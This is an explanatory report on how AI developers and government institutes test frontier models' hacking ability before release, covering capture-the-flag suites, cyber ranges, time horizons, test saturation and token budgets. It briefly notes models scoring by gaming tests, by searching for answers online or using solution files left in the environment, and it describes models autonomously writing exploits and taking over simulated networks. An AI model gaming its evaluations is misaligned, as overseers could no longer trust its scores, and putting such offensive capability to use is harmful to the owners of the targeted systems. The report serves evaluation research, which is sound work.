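# Testing the cyber capabilities of AI models reliably before they are released

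## What cyber capability tests are and what they decide

Cyber capability tests measure how well an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. AI developers and government institutes run these tests on new models, mostly before release, and use the results to decide how widely to offer a model and under what restrictions. The models are large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In a cyber test, the model works as an agent, which means it runs commands on a computer, reads the output and chooses its next step without a person guiding it.

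The results are hard to act on because the skill is dual-use, meaning that it helps both defenders and attackers. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from early 2026, when staff at Anthropic set its model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for flaws in the code of Mozilla's Firefox browser. After twenty minutes, the model identified a possible flaw, a memory error that could let an attacker overwrite data with malicious content. One researcher confirmed it on a separate virtual machine running the latest Firefox, two colleagues confirmed it again, and the team sent Mozilla a report with a patch that Claude had written. Over two weeks, the team found 22 vulnerabilities this way, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high-severity.

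An attacker could start from the same bug report that a maintainer needs for the repair, so Anthropic also gave the flaws back to the model and asked it to write exploits, which are working code that uses a flaw to attack. As proof, the code had to read and write a file on the target machine. Several hundred runs cost about $4,000 and produced two exploits, which worked only in a test version of the browser without its sandbox, the layer that limits the damage from such flaws. A month later, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported 181 working exploits when the exercise was repeated with a newer model. Anthropic had not explicitly trained Claude Mythos Preview for this. Carlini and colleagues attributed the gain to general progress in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching.

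Mozilla used an early version of the same model to find 271 vulnerabilities, and fixed them in a single Firefox release. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that attackers have long had the advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them. But a program has a finite number of flaws, so defenders can work through them once they are easy to find. Carlini and colleagues also expect defenders to have the advantage eventually, but are less sure about the near future, when careless releases could favour attackers. If they are right, a high score does not by itself show that a release would do harm. The risk also depends heavily on who gets the model first and how much they have patched by the time everyone else has it.

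### Three kinds of test

All the tests below are capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do when it tries. They don't measure what it tends to do unprompted or what its safeguards allow. Testers therefore often switch off the cyber classifier, a filter that a developer adds to a deployed model to block dangerous cyber requests.

The simplest format is the capture-the-flag task (CTF), a self-contained hacking puzzle that the agent solves by recovering a hidden string, the "flag". Scoring is automatic because it only requires checking whether the agent found the flag. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has a suite of 95 CTFs, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI sorts them into four levels of difficulty, from technical non-expert to expert. Each task tests a specific skill, such as reverse engineering (working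 out what a program does from its compiled form).

AISI also uses tasks like these to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled human would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* first estimates how long each task would take a human expert. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. It then uses the model's success rates across the whole suite to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed, say, 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, under a tight limit on computing, that was 16 minutes.

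A second kind of test uses real software. Carlini and colleagues run Anthropic's models against roughly a thousand open-source projects and grade the worst crash each model can cause on a five-step scale, from a basic crash to complete control over what the program executes. They also have the model search for zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maintainers do not know about. The agent gets the program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, plus a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. It reads the code, forms a guess, runs the program to check, and reports either nothing or a bug with a demonstration. Many copies work in parallel, each on a different file. Zero-days are useful for testing because the model cannot have memorised them from its training data. However, checking them takes human labour. Detection software can confirm that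 a memory error is real, but Anthropic still sends the most severe findings to specialists before it tells the maintainers.

Unlike either of these formats, a cyber range requires the agent to carry out a whole attack, in many steps, on a simulated computer network. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to takeover of a corporate network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. The score counts completed steps, so it includes partial progress. In the April 2026 results, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model averaged 22 steps and finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which comes from outside government, is an open set of ranges that covers both breaking in through web applications and moving through an internal network afterwards.

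### One attempt, from prompt to score

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens during a single attempt, under a protocol close to the one AISI used for 71 of its CTF tasks.

The tester sends the model a prompt that states the task. Software called a scaffold makes the model an agent by giving it tools, memory and repeated turns. The tools can be as simple as a command line and a Python interpreter. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it in an isolated environment and adds the output to the conversation, and the model takes its next turn. Long attempts exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once, so past a set length the scaffold replaces the earlier turns with a summary that the model writes.

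When the agent finds a likely flag, it submits it. The scaffold reports only whether the flag is correct, and the agent can continue after a wrong answer. The attempt ends when the agent submits the correct flag or uses up its token budget, which is the maximum amount of text it may process in one attempt, counted in tokens (word fragments). The budget for these CTFs was 50 million tokens, covering everything the model read and wrote, including its reasoning. The testers ran five attempts at each task, and a model's score is its average success rate.

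Each test leaves a transcript, the full record of the agent's messages and actions. The transcript matters because the score alone is ambiguous. As McFadyen and colleagues point out, a failure may mean only that the budget ran out. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test, and it covers prompts, tools and scaffolds as well as budgets. In its first year, AISI wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it had a long way to go before it could claim to elicit as much ability as a well-motivated attacker might.

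### Who tests, and what they decide with the results

Developers test their own models first because they have the earliest access and decide whether to release them. Their control over release is also the reason for outside testing. AISI, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has evaluated models since November 2023, in some cases before release and by arrangement with the companies. It has argued that an outside tester can check a company's claims without a conflict of interest, and that a state body can draw on national security expertise. At the time, it did not think the science was mature enough for anyone to certify a system as safe.

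The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both governments belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten members and publishes guidance on testing methods. METR, a research non-profit, estimates time horizons for software engineering, which is related to hacking but broader. Irregular is a security company that builds cyber tests, and its paper *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the users of its tests. Irregular also helped AISI build its harder CTFs, so the testers are less independent of one another than they appear.

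Developers and governments use the results to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability, set in advance, at which they require stronger safeguards or restricted access. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) collects the cyber thresholds of the Forum's members, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as of January 2026. Most are variations on two ideas: the model gives people with little expertise substantial help with sophisticated attacks, or it can carry out an attack from start to finish on its own. OpenAI, for example, had two levels. A model was "High" if it removed existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws. It was "Critical" if it could, among other things, find unknown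 flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help.

No test has a pass mark that matches a definition like that. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers must use judgement to interpret words such as "significant", that a single evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence would. Developers therefore have to make that judgement from many results. If they decide a model has crossed the threshold, they may add classifiers and monitoring, or limit who can use it, as Anthropic did when it first offered Mythos Preview only to selected industry partners and open-source developers.

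### When a verdict is reliable, and when it is fast enough

A reliable verdict has to meet five separate requirements.

The first is that the test is hard enough. A test is saturated when the best models pass it so often that it can no longer distinguish between them or put an upper limit on their ability, and by May 2026 AISI's narrow suite was close to saturation. The second is that the model had enough tokens, the right tools and a decent prompt. Otherwise a low score may reflect the setup rather than the model's ability.

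Third, the estimate must be precise. Agents behave differently from one attempt to the next. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at The Last Ones, so a tester who stopped after one attempt would probably have recorded no takeover.

Fourth, the model must succeed by solving the task. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* lists ways models score without doing so, including searching for the answers online and finding a solution file left in the test environment.

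The fifth requirement is that the task resembles real attacks. AISI's ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI would not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

A test can meet four of these requirements and still mislead. For example, a hundred attempts at an easy CTF measure the model's success rate on it very precisely but don't show the limit of the model's ability. Which requirement matters most depends on the verdict. A tester who concludes that a model falls short of a threshold mainly has to rule out poor elicitation, while one who concludes that it has crossed the threshold has more reason to worry that the model cheated or that the target was unrealistically easy to attack.

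A verdict is fast enough if it comes before the decision it is meant to inform. Three weeks of testing is fast enough for a release two months away, but too slow for one next week. The testing window is the time between a tester's first access to a model and the planned release or the deadline for results. How much testing fits into that window depends partly on the method. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes automated tests as relatively quick but often incomplete, and expert-led work as slower but better evidence of real risk.

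Starting earlier helps only up to a point, because the model may still be changing. Testers receive a checkpoint, a saved version of the model at one point in its training. AISI's April results for Mythos Preview were right for the checkpoint it tested, but it later received a newer one. AISI reported that the newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts instead of 3, and also completed a second range that the earlier one had failed to complete.

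Put together, these definitions yield an argument with four premises:

1. A reliable verdict on a model's cyber capability needs much measurement: hard tasks, large token budgets, repeated attempts, and people who read transcripts.
2. Measurement takes calendar time.
3. The time before release is short.
4. The release decision needs the verdict, because safeguards and access depend on whether the model has reached a threshold.

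If all four premises are true, and the time in the second is longer than the time in the third, the developer won't have a reliable verdict by the release date. It will have to postpone the release, decide on weaker evidence, or release the model in some restricted form while testing continues. The argument fails if any premise is false. Testers might manage with less measurement or run more of it in parallel. Developers might give access sooner. Or, contrary to the fourth premise, a developer might treat a model as over the threshold without waiting for proof, though this would withhold it from defenders who could have used it.

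## How quickly tests become too easy and how they are replaced

Hard tasks become outdated faster than anything else a reliable verdict needs. In April 2025, no AI model could complete any of AISI's expert-level CTFs, according to Basckeira's *UK Government Confirms AI That Completes Corporate Network Attacks Autonomously*. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview averaged a 68.6% success rate on AISI's most difficult tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 71.4%, the South Korean outlet Digital Today reported.

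Only the tasks that a model fails show where its ability ends, so a saturated test can't support the conclusion that a model falls short of a capability threshold. It can still support the conclusion that a model has crossed one.

### Measuring difficulty in human hours

To see how close a test is to saturation, testers can use time horizons, which place tasks and models on the same scale. Success usually falls as tasks get longer, so the tester can fit a falling S-shaped curve to the model's results. A common form is

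p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b × log2 t))

where p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes an expert time t, a stands for the model's overall ability, and b for how sharply success drops each time the task length doubles. The 80% time horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.8.

The human hours measure a task's difficulty and are a poor predictor of how long the model will take. GPT-5.5 solved one reverse-engineering task in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, although AISI thought a human expert could spend about 12 hours on it. Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty because, as AISI points out, models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and they easily complete others that people find hard.

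AISI uses the horizons mainly to track progress. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, at both the 50% and the 80% success level. By February 2026, it estimated that the horizon at the 80% level had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. The trend rests on few models, but leaving out any one of them only moves the estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's separate results for software engineering imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

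Then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat both of AISI's trends by a wide margin. AISI could not say whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend, and its suite could not show how far ahead they were. The suite has only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. With so few failures on the longest tasks, the data don't show at what task length the models' success rates fall, so the upper error bars are very large. AISI also had few human timings for those six tasks, so even its estimates of how long they take experts are uncertain.

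The models managed this with a simple scaffold and a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, which AISI considers relatively low. AISI keeps the budget low so that results are comparable over time and the models fail often enough to measure. Without this limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

The drawback is that the horizon then measures only what a model can do with a limited number of tokens. In its cyber ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects results to keep improving beyond that, especially for recent models. A low token limit therefore hides the most ability in the newest models, which are the ones awaiting a release decision. It may also make progress look slower than it is. A horizon measured this way is useful for comparing models, but a developer who used it to argue that a new model was below a threshold would understate the model's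 ability.

### Estimating how long a test will last

AISI's figures allow a rough estimate of how much longer a suite will remain useful. If the horizon doubles every D months, a horizon of H hours today will be H × 2^(m/D) hours after m months. The suite runs out when this reaches the length of its longest task, T. Solving for m gives

remaining life = D × log2(T ÷ H)

If a suite's longest task takes 12 hours and the best model has a horizon of 2 hours, the horizon has to double about 2.6 times (log2(12/2)) to reach 12 hours. At 4.7 months per doubling, the suite has about 12 months left. At 8 months per doubling, it has almost 21.

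The life of a test suite grows only with the logarithm of the length of its longest task. Doubling that length from 12 hours to 24 adds one doubling time, or 4.7 months. Adding another 4.7 months requires a 48-hour task.

Even so, the formula overestimates how long a suite will last, as AISI's own suite shows. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Twelve hours is 45 times as long, so at 4.7 months per doubling the suite should have lasted almost 26 months, until late 2027. It reached its limit by May 2026, after about eight months. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the strongest model on the suite at the time, but this can hardly explain the gap, because the formula would predict eight months only if the best model had a horizon of about 3.7 hours, 14 times that of Sonnet 4.5.

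The error arises partly because the formula assumes smooth growth, while ability jumps whenever a developer finishes a new model. A single release can amount to several doublings. A suite also becomes imprecise before models reach its longest task, because it has few tasks close to that length. If AISI's suite is precise only for tasks of up to 8 hours, the 12 months in the example shrink to 9.4.

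The token budget also affects how long a suite lasts. If the model in the example had a 4-hour horizon with a budget closer to what an attacker might spend, the suite would have about 7 months left instead of 12. A tester can keep the longer estimate by keeping the budget low, but the developer then learns less and less from the test about what the model can do.

### Three ranges, from first steps to completion

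Cyber ranges were expected to last longer because they require a whole attack instead of a single skill. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI switched from adapting public CTFs to building its own ranges because CTFs were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented the monitoring that real defenders use.

AISI's first two published ranges were The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a corporate network, has four subnets and about 20 hosts, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes Cooling Tower as a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

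Early models completed only part of the range. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, an unsigned wiki page and therefore a weak source, summarises AISI's March 2026 tests of seven models. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 15.6 of the 32 steps, about six times the result from 18 months earlier. The page says the range takes a human about 14 hours, while AISI's later estimate is 20. If both figures are reported correctly, expert estimates are imprecise. The difference is half a doubling, which changes the result of the lifetime formula by more than two months.

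Models began completing ranges in full in April 2026. The later results in the table come from AISI for the first two ranges and from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* for a newer range, Zero Energy.

| Range | Model | Attempts that completed the range |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
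| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to say much about the difference between 3 and 6. But a single completion shows that the model can complete a range, and by May both older ranges had been completed. The number of steps was a poor guide to difficulty, since the 7-step range went uncompleted for longer than the 32-step one.

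AISI had been preparing harder ranges. According to *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, AISI was already using a third, unpublished range called Doing Life, which no model had solved. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. This network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, most importantly, no deliberately planted route for an attacker, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

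The agent starts on a machine with access to the network but no login for it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the agent must recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the main administrator account in the research part of the network. AISI gave the models this goal but no hints. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in any earlier range. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, 29 times the budget in the time-horizon suite.

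AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* adds that AISI had been raising its forecasts throughout the year, but models still improved faster than it predicted. So AISI's forecasts, like the lifetime formula, overestimated how long tests would stay difficult.

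It may be too early to call Zero Energy saturated, because a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of reach at the start. The models still had no passwords and had to break into hardened machines, but they skipped part of the intended problem. AISI plans to fix this and to test two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. Starting outside may be considerably harder. The part of the attack that begins inside is almost certainly saturated, since the two Astra models finished all 23 runs that went to completion.

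Zero Energy also jumped from no completions with GPT-5.6 Sol to completion on every attempt with its successor. Sol's results alone would have given a tester no warning. Scores that count partial progress, like the steps in The Last Ones, give some warning because they rise before the first full success. They are easy to define if the builder has planned a route through the test, but much harder otherwise.

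Once every run succeeds, time and cost can still separate the models. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to solve the range, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. From these figures, a developer can see that the newer model is the better attacker, and a defender can see that the attack is getting cheaper. Neither can see from them what either model would fail to do.

### What happened to the public benchmarks

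Outside the institutes, researchers and companies mostly rely on public task sets, which are becoming too easy even faster. One of these is Cybench, a set of CTF tasks from professional competitions. In November 2025, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety report that accompanied the model, that it solved about 82% of Cybench tasks with a single attempt per task. OpenAI reported in the same month that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 80% of CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on real flaws in web applications. GPT-5, released in August, had solved 40%. On OpenAI's internal CTFs, the score rose from 27% to 76% over the same three months.

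The Next Web's *AI’s hacking skills are outgrowing the tests built to measure them* (2026) cites a remark in Stanford's 2026 AI Index that evaluations meant to be challenging for years "are saturated in months." It also reports that, according to the co-founder of Armadin, which uses AI to probe its customers' defences, the company's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and by late 2025 it had dismissed these benchmarks as useless. The co-founder has an interest in saying this because Armadin sells the capability these benchmarks measure, but the developers' own figures also suggest that tests quickly become too easy.

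Newer public tests use real software. In ExploitBench, the model gets a vulnerability and must write a complete working exploit, which is a harder and more directly dangerous skill than finding a flag. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, used it in July 2026 for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). About six weeks later, *GPT-6 Astra Scored 100% on an AI Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Goryachev, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached the maximum score, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If that figure holds, the test two governments used in July could no longer measure the upper limit of the best model's ability by early September.

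Irregular's tests have gone through the same cycle. When it wrote *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, models had mostly saturated its tests of individual skills, including those it had rated as hard, but none had solved any of its new scenario tests, which chain many skills together. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by contrast, Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved a scenario that no earlier OpenAI model had solved. Astra also scored 100% on two of the three groups of individual challenges, network attacks and exploitation. On the third, evasion (avoiding detection), it scored 52%, barely above Sol's 51%. A suite can therefore become too easy to test whether a model can break in but still be useful for testing whether it can do so unnoticed.

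In late June 2026, Irregular also launched a benchmark that covers running code on a remote machine, gaining higher privileges and breaking into a restricted network. The security company Wiz and the testing company Vals AI are working on rival benchmarks.

At least one difficult set of challenges was still mostly unsolved in September. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 FrontierCyber challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Its successes included attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This result is useful for a release decision because it shows both what the model can do and where it fails. But the share solved more than doubled from one model to the next, so the set may not stay useful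 for long.

### What takes the time when testers build a new test

The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and that, according to AISI, models solved it the first time it was used. The ability of the best models doubles in slightly less than five months, so by the time a team finishes a test designed around today's best model, the best models are about twice as capable.

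A builder can use the lifetime formula to work out how long the tasks in a new suite need to be. If the suite takes five months to build and should then last a year, it has to stay ahead of 17 months of progress, which is 3.6 doublings at 4.7 months each. Its longest task must therefore be about 12 times the current horizon, or more than 24 hours if the horizon is 2 hours. Even that is probably too short, because the formula overestimates how long a suite lasts.

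Writing these tasks takes skill. A CTF author chooses a flaw, builds a program or server around it and works out a solution. A range needs many machines with believable configurations. For AISI's earlier ranges, experts arranged hosts, services and vulnerabilities into a chain of steps. AISI's later range, Zero Energy, has three separately administered Windows networks, a dedicated workstation for administrators, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on the machines. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

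Timing experts adds to this, and each time the models' ability doubles, a new timing takes twice as many expert hours. Timing a 24-hour task three times takes nine eight-hour working days, and doing this for six such tasks takes 54. Several experts can work at once, which may shorten the calendar time, but they must be able to complete the task, and such people are scarce and expensive. This helps to explain why AISI has so few timings where it needs them most.

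Someone also has to check that the tasks are solvable. A task works if a model has solved it, but one that nobody has solved may be either very hard or broken, and testers rely on the unsolved tasks to set an upper limit on what a model can do. AISI had such a case with GPT-5.5, which did not reliably solve the sixth of the long tasks with 2.5 million tokens. The model solved it on every attempt once AISI removed the token limit, so the limit had been the obstacle.

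Most tests come with their author's own solution, which shows that they can be solved. Zero Energy has no such solution, because nobody planted a route to the target. The NCSC's review found no complete path either, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which relies on a second-hand summary for this point. When GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, the reason could have been that no path existed. The Astra models later ruled that out, but testers can't count on a stronger model becoming available to validate a test.

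Without a planted route, a task's difficulty is no longer limited by what the builder thought of. But the builder can't easily confirm that the task is possible, estimate how long it should take a human or award points for partial progress. Review can also miss errors, as AISI's own checks missed the router error in a range that its builders had spent five months on.

### Ways to build faster

Teams can create tasks more quickly from known flaws than by inventing new ones. CyberGym, for example, uses vulnerabilities from real software projects. A project's history contains the vulnerable version, the repaired version and often a description of the bug. A script can install the vulnerable version, give it to the agent and check whether the agent's input triggers the bug there but not in the repaired version. The repair is also good evidence that the flaw exists. With enough such records, a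 team can generate hundreds of tasks in the time it would take to write a few by hand.

These tasks also become outdated because the description of each flaw and its repair are public, so a model trained after publication may have read them. Testers therefore have to replace old flaws with recent ones for each generation of models. The set covers only the kinds of bugs that people have already found, and it tests models on individual flaws rather than whole attacks.

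Even a low error rate can spoil the part of a test that is supposed to show a model's limits. Suppose that a script generates 500 tasks and that 25 of them, or 5%, are impossible because of installation errors. A perfect model would score 95%, and a tester might conclude that models could still improve on the suite. If the best model solves 450 tasks, half of the remaining 50 are broken. Having people examine only the tasks that no model has solved would find the impossible ones with less work than checking the whole suite. Tasks that are accidentally easy need a separate check, since models do solve those.

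Testers could also have AI models write the tasks. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* recommends this, along with matches between AI attackers and AI defenders. But if the only proof that a task is solvable is that a model has solved it, this method can't produce tasks too hard for current models, which are the ones in short supply. A match between two AI systems avoids saturation because the opponent improves as well. However, it shows which side is stronger, while a capability threshold depends on whether a model can do a particular kind of damage.

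Shared software saves time on the parts of testing other than the tasks themselves. In May 2024, AISI released Inspect, a free toolkit for running tests on AI models and scoring and recording the results. Its companion collection holds more than 200 ready-made evaluations, on many subjects besides hacking. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, tried Inspect for three months and then dropped its own framework, saying Inspect had features that "would take us months to build ourselves". In June 2026, AISI added its Engineering Playbook, which describes how to run tests reproducibly, isolate them, manage access to the models, give researchers a place to work and host very large models. A new institute can now start from the methods and much of the code that AISI spent two years developing.

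Companies also sell ready-made ranges. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of scenarios and the ability to run many copies of a range at once. Buying one saves building time, but AISI still needed five months for Zero Energy, even with SpecterOps' help. Tooling and suppliers shorten the routine work, but they help less with designing a network that the best models can't yet break into and checking that it behaves as intended.

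Testers can avoid doing this work during the testing window by having the next range ready before the model arrives. AISI had Zero Energy ready in time for the Astra models. But if a model passes the hardest test available, the tester can't build a harder one before the release date, and the developer has to make the release decision without knowing the upper limit of what the model can do.

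## How much computing each attempt needs

A hard task measures little if the tester stops the agent too soon. On a CTF, an agent that runs out of tokens one command short of the flag gets the same score as one that never understood the problem.

Testers limit the tokens, turns, running time or money spent on each attempt to keep tests affordable and comparable. For a long time these limits had little effect on results, because models lost track of what they had done and couldn't recover from mistakes. Longer attempts cost more and mostly still failed. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that the newest models did benefit from longer attempts.

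For this study, AISI and Irregular each ran some of their private cyber tasks on models from November 2025 and earlier. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Recent models productively used budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models couldn't solve them.

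Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, which means that each doubling added about the same number of percentage points:

success at budget B = success at budget B₀ + g × log2(B ÷ B₀)

Here g is the gain in success rate per doubling of the token budget. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The larger budget is 4.6 doublings of the smaller one, so g is about 5.4 percentage points. At that rate, the model would need about 650 million tokens to succeed half the time.

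The study had enough attempts to show that success rises with the budget, but too few to estimate the success rates precisely. AISI also couldn't say exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffolds.

### Ability as a curve

In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues tested the same idea on a wider range of tasks. They ran six models on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens. They also included AISI's existing results for ten models on 71 CTFs, with up to 50 million tokens, and for five models on The Last Ones, with up to 100 million.

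Each result is reported as a curve of success rate against tokens used. An attempt counts as 0 until the agent solves the task and as 1 from then on, and the curve is the average over all attempts. One long attempt also shows what would have happened at every smaller token budget. If the curve is still rising at the end, the final score is a lower bound on the model's ability.

On the CTFs, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. But the bar for "still improving" was low. A model met it if its success rate rose over the last doubling of tokens by the equivalent of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase. With 71 tasks and five attempts at each, two more successes in the 355 attempts during that doubling are enough. So 50 million tokens doesn't reach the limit of these models, but the remaining gain could be small.

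Three of the five models were also still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably because it reached the limit of its ability early, and Mythos Preview probably because it had already completed most of the steps.

Extra tokens don't help with everything. On a set of medical questions, all six models stopped improving within 16,000 tokens, and on one software benchmark, raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published around the start of July 2026, suggests that extra tokens help most when agents can check their own work. Hacking fits this description well because an agent can run an exploit and see whether it works.

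Newer models gain the most from a large budget. McFadyen and colleagues distinguished three possible reasons: newer models may solve harder tasks, solve the same tasks more consistently, or solve them with fewer tokens. They found all three on the CTFs, and the first two were strongest on the harder tasks. But according to AISI, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

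Time horizons depend considerably on the token budget. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% time horizon of roughly 2 hours. With 50 million, AISI estimates it at roughly 14 hours. The increase is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the 4.7-month doubling time that AISI measured with the smaller budget.

The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the suite's longest task takes only 12 hours. AISI estimates it using a fit that penalizes extreme values. The penalty makes an estimate possible when there are few failures, but it can't make up for the lack of longer tasks. The rise in a recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours is better supported because both figures are well within the suite's range.

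For models from the past year, the trend in these horizons was also about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A trend that much steeper would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months. A developer that plans its safeguards around the slower trend would expect dangerous abilities later than they arrive.

### Why a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first

The number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time the task would take a skilled human. AISI compared the two for 78 of its own CTFs and 211 of METR's software tasks, using the cheapest successful attempt by any model at each task. The relationship follows a power law:

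tokens needed = c × t^k

where t is the human time, c is a constant and k is between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a human twice as long therefore needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

Suppose that a one-hour task needs 1 million tokens and that k is 1. A cap of 10 million tokens is then just enough for a ten-hour task. The agent can't finish a 20-hour task, however skilled it is, unless it finds a shorter way. Success therefore falls as tasks get longer, just as it would if the model lacked the skill. In a real example, no model completed The Last Ones, a 20-hour task, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

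The power law is only a rough guide, because individual tasks vary a lot around the trend, AISI has tested it only for hacking and software, and more efficient models could lower the number of tokens needed. AISI summarises the trend as thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. These round numbers rise much faster than they would with an exponent of 1.0, so they are best read as loose orders of magnitude.

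A token budget 20 times larger raised the horizon only sevenfold, which suggests that the models failed many of the longer tasks for reasons other than a lack of tokens. If tokens had been the only obstacle, the models should have been able to complete tasks at least 20 times longer.

### One long attempt or many short ones

A tester with 100 million tokens can use them all on one attempt or divide them among ten. A single long attempt gives the agent time to explore and fix its mistakes, while ten short ones help if it tends to commit early to a bad idea, because each attempt starts fresh.

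If p(B) is the chance of success with budget B, one long attempt succeeds with probability p(B). The chance that at least one of n shorter, independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p(B ÷ n))^n

Splitting 100 million tokens across ten attempts at The Last Ones leaves 10 million for each. No model has completed the range with so few, so p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is close to zero, and ten attempts are hardly better than one. Restarting helps only when each attempt is long enough to finish the task.

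McFadyen and colleagues compared a single long attempt with several shorter ones on their five non-cyber benchmarks. Dividing the largest budget into ten attempts raised the average score on the medical questions from 0.50 to 0.78. On the three benchmarks where agents work with tools over many turns, as they do in hacking, the gain was only 0.03 to 0.06, and it appeared only near the largest budgets. Newer models generally gained less from restarting, and a few did worse.

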